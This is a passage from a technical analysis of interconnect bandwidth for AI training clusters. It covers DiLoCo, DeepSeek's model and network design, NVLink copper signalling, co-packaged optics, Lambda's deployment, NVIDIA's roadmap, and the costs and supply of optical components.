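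Google DeepMind (2026) also used the method to train a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions connected at 2 to 5 Gb/s. At 5 Gb/s, sending a full set of 16-bit gradients takes 38 seconds, so exchanging them after every step would have been very slow.

This model is still small compared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has more than 130 times as many weights. Bandwidth probably wouldn't prevent DiLoCo from working at that size. A full set of 4-bit outer gradients for V4-Pro would take 8 seconds to send over a single 800 Gb/s connection. If each step took 20 seconds, as V3's did, an exchange every 100 steps would occupy the connection 0.4% of the time. Ordinary training, which sends 16-bit gradients every step, would need 32 seconds to send them, longer than the step itself. It is less certain that DiLoCo would produce as good a model, but experiments so far suggest that the model would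 be only slightly worse with few replicas.

DiLoCo leaves the traffic inside each copy of the model unchanged. Chips that share layers or experts still have to exchange activations in every layer of every step. In DeepSeek-V3's training run, each GPU sent up to about 300 GB of expert traffic between servers per step, but only about 1.3 GB of 16-bit gradients to the other copy of the model. Applying DiLoCo to those two copies would have removed less than 1% of the combined traffic. DiLoCo is most useful for joining distant data centres, or for models with many copies and little other communication.

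### Designing models and hardware together

Developers can also choose a model's dimensions to suit the interconnect. V4-Pro sends each token to fewer but wider experts than V3 does. Per token, its routed experts perform 12.5% more arithmetic in each layer while sending 25% less data. Widening experts can keep helping as models grow, but if the arithmetic per token stays the same, each token must use fewer of them. Doubling V4-Pro's expert width would reduce the number from six to three.

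Using fewer layers also helps, though DeepSeek gained nothing more from this between V3 and V4-Pro. Larger batches help too, up to the critical batch size. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo's second optimizer makes larger batches workable, even with one replica.

V3 can also predict an extra token in each pass and check it in the next. Zhao and colleagues report that 80 to 90% of these predictions are correct, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast. Each round of exchanges then yields more text, so startup delays add less time per token. The bytes sent per token do not fall, because the model still has to process every prediction, including the wrong ones.

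DeepSeek adapted the network as well as the model, connecting each of a server's eight GPUs to a separate network, or plane. With two levels of 64-port switches, eight planes can serve 16,384 GPUs, while a single network can serve 2,048. DeepSeek estimates that the design costs about $4,400 per connection, compared with $7,500 for a three-level network. V3 trained equally fast on this design and on a conventional single network, at 19.9 seconds per step. The design makes bandwidth cheaper for a large cluster but doesn't reduce traffic.

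DeepSeek could not fix other problems in software. Zhao and colleagues asked chipmakers for a separate processor to handle communication, which would free the 20 reserved cores for arithmetic. They wanted NVLink and the scale-out network to work as one system, so that hardware could forward, copy and add up data across both. They also asked for control over which traffic goes first, because loading stored conversations from the CPU can delay messages between experts.

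By 2026, DeepSeek's requests had shifted towards improving overlap. In *DeepSeek-V4*, it asked for enough power to run arithmetic, memory and network at full load together. It also asked for faster signals between GPUs. Its current software has each GPU fetch tokens from the others, because notifying the receiver of every small message would take too long.

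## What limits the growth of bandwidth

Chipmakers can speed up arithmetic by fitting more circuits onto a chip or by using numbers with fewer bits, but neither change gets more data off the chip. To increase link bandwidth, they have to send more bits over each wire, find room for more wires, or switch from copper to optical fibre. NVLink bandwidth has grown by about 30% a year, but the next doubling looks harder than the previous ones.

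### Faster signals over copper

NVLink sends data over pairs of copper wires as a rapid series of voltage levels, called symbols. NVIDIA has used a different method for each of its last three speed increases.

| GPU | Pairs of wires | Gb/s per pair | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 96 | 50, one way | Twice as many symbols per second as the V100 |
| H100 | 72 | 100, one way | Four voltage levels instead of two |
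| GB200 | 72 | 200, one way | Twice as many symbols per second again |
| Rubin | 72 | Up to 200 each way | Both directions at once |

With four voltage levels, each symbol carries two bits instead of one. But the levels are only a third as far apart, so it takes less noise to confuse them. Eight levels would add just one more bit per symbol and reduce the spacing to a seventh of the original. Sending symbols faster leaves less time for each one. At Blackwell's 100 billion symbols per second, each lasts ten trillionths of a second, in which the signal travels about 2 mm.

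Rubin's interconnect uses each pair of wires in both directions at once. Each end subtracts its own outgoing signal from the voltage on the wire to recover the incoming one. *Nvidia* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026), an analysis of the company's March announcements, describes 72 such pairs per GPU, which can together send 14.4 Tb/s, or 1,800 GB/s. This doubled Blackwell's bandwidth without adding wires, but NVIDIA can't double it the same way again. The revised figure of 1,500 GB/s averages 167 Gb/s per pair each way.

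The industry's next target is about 400 Gb/s per pair. According to Patel and colleagues, NVIDIA has not managed this doubling because such fast circuits take up too much of the chip's edge, use too much power and can't send signals far enough. A pair that carried 400 Gb/s in one direction would also carry no more in total than Rubin's pairs were designed to carry. Links can fall short at lower speeds too. The chip company Groq, whose technology NVIDIA has licensed for $20 billion, never sold its second-generation chip because the links failed to reach their advertised 112 Gb/s.

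Faster signals also travel less far over copper, because copper weakens high frequencies more than low ones. Ethernet standards for copper cables without amplifiers aim for a reach of 3 metres at 50 Gb/s per pair, 2 metres at 100 Gb/s and 1 metre at 200 Gb/s. This is one reason NVIDIA packs 72 GPUs into a single rack with the NVLink switches in the middle. In Kyber, its planned rack for 144 GPUs, even the path across a switch tray is too long for the copper tracks of a circuit board, so NVIDIA uses cables there. Groq's third-generation chips use slower 100 Gb/s links and can still connect neighbouring racks over copper cables with built-in amplifiers.

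### Space at the edge of the chip

Arithmetic circuits fill the area of a chip, but most connections to other chips leave from its edge. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* gives 858 mm² as the area of the largest die that current equipment can print. A die that size measures 26 by 33 mm, so its edge is 118 mm long. Better manufacturing fits more arithmetic circuits into that area but doesn't lengthen the edge.

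Joining several dies in one package adds area faster than edge. Two of these dies side by side have twice the area of one but only 1.4 times the outer edge, and a block of four has four times the area but only twice the edge. If arithmetic grows with area and bandwidth with edge, a four-die package has twice the compute-to-bandwidth ratio of a single die. Memory connections take up space along the same edge, so a designer who adds links may have to give up some memory bandwidth.

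NVIDIA could probably fit more than 72 pairs per GPU, but each pair also needs a wire through the rack and a port on a switch. A Kyber rack with 144 GPUs already needs 10,368 pairs. NVIDIA plans to run them through a midplane, a large circuit board between the GPUs and the switches. According to 龙's article on the rack's problems, *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, the manufacturer makes this 78-layer board by pressing three 26-layer boards together. Cables could replace the board, but the rack would need more than 20,000 of them, weigh at least 30% more and lose more of each signal.

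### The power needed for Rubin's NVLink

Engineers measure the energy needed to send a bit in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. A link's power is its energy per bit multiplied by the number of bits it sends per second.

Rubin's NVLink carries 1,500 GB/s, or 12 trillion bits per second, each way. The example below assumes 5 pJ per bit, a plausible figure for a fast copper link, counting the circuits at both ends of the wire. The GPU sends at one end of its outgoing wires and receives at one end of its incoming wires, so its own share is

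12 trillion bits per second × 5 pJ per bit = 60 watts.

The NVLink circuits in each GPU use 60 watts, and the switches use another 60 watts at the other ends of the links. NVIDIA's figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs per 100 MW leaves 2,500 watts for each GPU and its share of the data centre. If the GPU itself uses 2,000 watts, its NVLink circuits account for 3% of that, and the circuits at both ends are equivalent to 6%. These shares would double if the links used 10 pJ per bit.

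Under the same assumptions, Rubin uses about 0.11 pJ per operation at full 8-bit speed. Sending a byte through a switch to another GPU takes 80 pJ, as much energy as 700 operations, but Rubin performs 11,700 operations in the time it takes to send that byte. Doubling NVLink bandwidth over copper would therefore add only about 6% to the power. Inside a rack, the speed of the wires and the space for them look like tighter limits than energy.

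### Optical links and their power

Fast links longer than a few metres need optical fibre. Most of these links use pluggable modules, which are small cartridges in the front panel of a switch or server. The chip sends an electrical signal across the circuit board to the module, which cleans up the signal and uses a laser to turn it into light. A module at the other end turns the light back into an electrical signal.

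Co-packaged optics (CPO) moves the conversion between electrical and optical signals into the same package as the switch chip. This shortens the electrical path from inches to millimetres, so the signal loses less strength and needs no extra chips to restore it (Rojas, 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*). In NVIDIA's switches, the lasers stay outside the package, in units that technicians can replace.

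Co-packaging saves a large share of the power used by a switch's optics, but a smaller share of the switch's total power. 李 reports in *回应SemiAnalysis？* that one of NVIDIA's co-packaged switches uses about 3.95 kW, compared with 7 kW for a standard one. That is a 44% reduction, although NVIDIA advertised a 3.5-fold improvement in power efficiency. The two figures agree if the 3.5-fold gain applies only to the optics. In that case, the 3.05 kW saving would come from cutting optical power from 4.27 kW to 1.22 kW. Across 144 ports of 800 Gb/s, this is about 30 W per port (37 pJ per bit) with pluggable modules and 8.5 W (11 pJ per bit) with co-packaged optics.

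These estimates help explain why NVLink still runs over copper. Rubin's NVLink bandwidth equals that of 15 such ports. The next table compares the power each technology would need to link one GPU to the switches. The optical rows include only the power used to convert signals to and from light.

| Technology | Watts per 800 Gb/s port | Watts at the GPU's end | Watts at both ends | Both ends, share of a 2,000-watt GPU |
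|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, at 5 pJ per bit | 4 | 60 | 120 | 6% |
| Co-packaged optics | 8.5 | 130 | 250 | 13% |
| Pluggable modules | 30 | 440 | 890 | 44% |

A 72-GPU rack with pluggable modules would use about 64 kW just to convert NVLink signals. Patel and colleagues write that the modules also made an earlier design for 576 Blackwell GPUs in one scale-up domain far too expensive. Co-packaged optics makes such designs more realistic, but copper is still cheaper to run over distances it can reach.

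NVIDIA is also researching ways to get more optical bandwidth from each millimetre of chip edge. One prototype, described in Photonics Online's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Gen CPO Prototype With Optics On Silicon Interposer*, puts the optics on the same piece of silicon that carries the computing chips, where connections can be shorter and closer together. Another avoids the need for extremely fast circuits by sending eight colours of light through one fibre at up to 32 Gb/s each, for a total of 256 Gb/s. NVIDIA has not announced products based on either prototype.

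### Optical circuit switches

An ordinary switch turns incoming light into electrical signals, reads where each packet of data is going, and turns the signals back into light. An optical circuit switch redirects the light without converting it. Google's version uses arrays of tiny mirrors that tilt to connect one fibre to another. The mirrors reflect light at any data rate, so Google can keep the switch when it installs faster chips.

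Morgan (2026) writes in *Salience Labs Wants To Scale Up AI With Silicon Photonics Optical Switch* that these optical switches make Google's largest TPU clusters possible and let the company rearrange them for different jobs. Google reported in 2023 that the optical switches and related components made up less than 5% of the cost and less than 3% of the power of its TPU v4 supercomputer. These are Google's own figures for a network in which each chip connects directly to only a few neighbours, so they don't show what a switched network like NVLink would save.

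Optical circuit switches can't change connections fast enough for an MoE model, whose tokens go to different destinations at every layer. Switches that use mirrors or liquid crystals, the two established methods, take milliseconds to change a connection. The British startup Salience Labs has a 32-port switch that steers light inside a silicon chip and probably takes less than 300 microseconds. In 300 microseconds, a Rubin GPU could send 450 MB over NVLink. Operators can still use these switches to set up the network before a job or to route around a broken machine.

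### Lambda's cluster

In November 2026, the cloud company Lambda announced that it had connected more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in Quebec with NVIDIA's co-packaged optical switches. It called this the first large-scale deployment of the technology. The switches form the scale-out network between GB300 NVL72 racks, while NVLink inside each rack still uses copper.

Lambda also compared the switches with conventional optics. Photonics Online's *Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches*, Lambda's own release, reports identical throughput and slightly lower latency. The latency reduction grew from 3.8% within a rack to 10.1% in the largest configuration tested. The median temperature of the optics was 36°C, compared with 51°C for pluggable modules. EconoTimes' *Lambda cuts network delays in AI cluster tests, Nvidia says* (2026) points out that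 NVIDIA, in its account of the tests, didn't say when they took place or how long they lasted.

The main benefit of the new optics is lower power. The network is no faster, because each port still carries 800 Gb/s. A two-level network of 144-port switches, with one port per GPU and no oversubscription, can connect 10,368 GPUs using 216 switches. Saving 3.05 kW per switch would reduce the cluster's power use by about 660 kW, or 64 watts per GPU. That is roughly 3% if each GPU and its share of the rack use 2,000 watts.

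The reliability gains are still unproven. NVIDIA advertises up to 15 times higher reliability, and ServerNews' *Lambda развернула CPO-коммутаторы NVIDIA Quantum-X* (2026) adds that the system needs a quarter as many lasers, so fewer parts can fail. But optics are only one cause of failed training jobs. When Meta trained Llama 3, it attributed 35 of its 419 unexpected interruptions to network switches and cables. Making those 15 times rarer would have prevented about 33 interruptions, or 8% of the total. Lambda's lower temperatures are consistent with better reliability, but confirming a 15-fold gain would require failure data collected over a long period.

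### NVIDIA's roadmap after Rubin

NVIDIA plans to follow Rubin with Rubin Ultra and then, in 2028, with Feynman. The announced bandwidth per rack grows quickly, partly because the racks will hold more GPUs. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave*, gives about 130 TB/s for a Blackwell rack and more than 1 PB/s (1,000 TB/s) for a Feynman rack. The table divides these and other rack totals, which count both directions, by the number of GPU packages.

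| Rack | Planned or actual year | GPUs | Rack total, TB/s | Per GPU, GB/s one way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 2024 | 72 | 130 | 900 |
| Rubin NVL72, final specification | 2026 | 72 | 216 | 1,500 |
| Rubin Ultra, as announced in 2025 | 2027 | 144 | 1,500 | 5,200 |
| Rubin Ultra, as of March 2026 | 2027 | 144 | 518 | 1,800 |
| Feynman | 2028 | 144 | Over 1,000 | Over 3,500 |

If the Feynman rack holds 144 GPUs, as NVIDIA's plans for Kyber suggest, it would have twice as many GPUs as the Blackwell rack and 3.9 times the bandwidth per GPU. Bandwidth per GPU would grow by 40% a year, faster than NVLink has grown so far. If Feynman arrived a year late, the rate would be 31%.

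It is less clear how NVIDIA would reach this figure. Patel and colleagues expect the links inside Feynman racks to stay copper, with no increase in speed per pair. Each GPU would then need about 140 pairs of wires instead of 72. Optical links from the GPU could avoid the extra wiring. NVIDIA's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts in March that the largest Feynman system, which would join eight Kyber racks into one domain of 1,152 GPUs, would be "all CPO" (co-packaged optics). Patel and colleagues think NVIDIA will more likely use optics only between the racks.

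Sources also disagree about Rubin Ultra's NVLink bandwidth. The Next Platform expects it to be twice Rubin's, while Patel and colleagues give 1,800 GB/s, the same figure NVIDIA first announced for Rubin. The difference greatly affects the compute-to-bandwidth ratio. In 2025, NVIDIA announced 5,000 PFLOP/s at 8 bits for a rack of 144 Rubin Ultra packages, or about 35 PFLOP/s per package.

| Version of Rubin Ultra | 8-bit PFLOP/s | NVLink, GB/s | Ratio, 8-bit |
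|---|---|---|---|
| Four dies, 2025 announcement | 35 | 5,200 | 6,700 |
| Four dies, NVLink twice Rubin's original speed | 35 | 3,600 | 9,700 |
| Four dies, NVLink at Rubin's original speed | 35 | 1,800 | 19,400 |
| Two dies, NVLink at Rubin's original speed | 17.5 | 1,800 | 9,700 |

The last row is now the most relevant, because SemiAnalysis reported in July 2026 that NVIDIA had cancelled the four-die version. According to 龙, SemiAnalysis estimates that the remaining two-die version has about half the performance. *Probleme beim Packaging* (Schilling, 2026) attributes the cancellation to difficulties in packaging the dies. At the same 1,800 GB/s, the smaller chip's ratio would be slightly lower than Rubin's 11,700. NVIDIA has not announced Feynman's arithmetic speed, but at 3,500 GB/s, any speed above about 40 PFLOP/s would give it a higher 8-bit ratio than Rubin's.

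### Delays and smaller plans

Rubin Ultra's expected bandwidth fell by about two thirds between the 2025 announcement and March 2026. Even Feynman's figure of more than 1 PB/s per rack could be lower than the 1.5 PB/s NVIDIA once planned for 2027. NVIDIA may have calculated these totals differently, so the comparison is approximate. The name "NVL576" originally referred to a single rack of 576 dies, but now refers to 576 GPU packages in eight racks.

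The Kyber rack may also be delayed, to 2028, because of problems manufacturing its midplane, according to SemiAnalysis findings reported by James (2026) in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*. NVIDIA had considered placing two 72-GPU racks back to back and joining them with copper, but reportedly dropped the idea after cloud companies objected to the unusual design and the extra maintenance. SemiAnalysis also expected NVIDIA to delay the eight-rack NVL576 or build only a few.

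*PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) reports that NVIDIA denied the delay within days and said its roadmap had not changed. NVIDIA again described the roadmap as on track in its November results. SemiAnalysis' account is more specific than these denials, since it names the faulty part and the cancelled products, but it relies on unnamed sources. A company planning a cluster for 2027 would be safer assuming 72 GPUs per domain. In that case, Rubin Ultra would not enlarge the domain and would provide at most 20% more NVLink bandwidth per GPU than Rubin.

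### UALink and Ethernet

Competitors are developing alternatives to NVLink that several companies can build. The first version of UALink, an open standard backed by AMD and others, was published in April 2025 and supports up to 1,024 accelerators at 200 Gb/s per lane. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, began work on Ethernet for scale-up networks in October 2025. NVIDIA joined that effort along with AMD, Broadcom and Meta.

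AMD advertises 260 TB/s of bandwidth for Helios, its rack of 72 MI455X GPUs, which carries UALink traffic over Ethernet. This is 1,800 GB/s per GPU each way, 20% more than Rubin's final figure. SemiAnalysis said AMD's later MI500X and Google's TPU v8i could have larger scale-up domains than Rubin Ultra if Kyber is late.

Open standards could lower prices by giving buyers more suppliers, but they still face copper's limits because their lanes run at about the same speed as NVLink's. Optical suppliers are also trying to sell to companies that use these standards. At the Open Compute Project's 2026 summit, the startup Lightmatter showed a switch and an accelerator server with co-packaged optics, both built to the project's open designs (Photonics Online, *Lightmatter Delivers Open Rack CPO Switch And XPU Scale-Up Server*, 2026).

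### Cost and supply

The network is a substantial but not dominant part of a cluster's price. In the quarter to October 2025, networking products brought in $8.2 billion, or 16%, of NVIDIA's $51.2 billion in data-centre revenue. DeepSeek's estimates of $4,400 to $7,500 per scale-out network connection give a similar share, which would be 11 to 18% of the combined price of a connection and a $34,000 H100, excluding the rest of the server.

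For many jobs, buyers gain more from faster arithmetic than from faster links. The table shows what happens to a job that initially spends 10% of each step on exposed communication if arithmetic speed keeps doubling while the links and the job stay the same.

| Arithmetic speed | Share of step spent on exposed communication | Speedup from doubling arithmetic | Speedup from doubling bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
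| 1× | 10% | 1.82 | 1.05 |
| 2× | 18% | 1.69 | 1.10 |
| 4× | 31% | 1.53 | 1.18 |
| 8× | 47% | 1.36 | 1.31 |

Suppose the network makes up 15% of the cluster's price and doubling its bandwidth doubles its cost. The upgrade pays for itself only if the job runs more than 15% faster, which requires exposed communication to take at least 26% of the step. In the table, communication reaches that share after arithmetic speed has quadrupled. The two larger jobs that Ding and colleagues simulated fell far short of a 15% gain, so their owners would do better to buy more GPUs. Some of the smaller jobs gained enough to justify the upgrade. Buyers therefore have a reason to let arithmetic speed grow faster than bandwidth for a while and pay for better links later.

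Supply shortages could delay a move to optics even when buyers want it. 李 reports that Morgan Stanley expects manufacturers to ship 6 to 7 million optical engines, the components that convert signals to light, in 2027. The market had expected 20 to 30 million. Only 50 to 60% of the stacked chips inside them work, and 20 to 50% survive assembly. If every engine has to pass both steps, 10 to 30% of those started are usable. In June, SemiAnalysis also cut its forecast for NVIDIA's co-packaged switches.

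If each engine carries 1.6 Tb/s, connecting one Rubin GPU to its NVLink switches would take 15 engines, counting both ends. A supply of 6.5 million engines would connect about 430,000 GPUs, with none left for scale-out networks. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Even at $100,000 of revenue per GPU, including its share of the rack and network, that is more than a million GPUs in three months. Most GPUs sold in 2027 will therefore have to use copper for their scale-up links.
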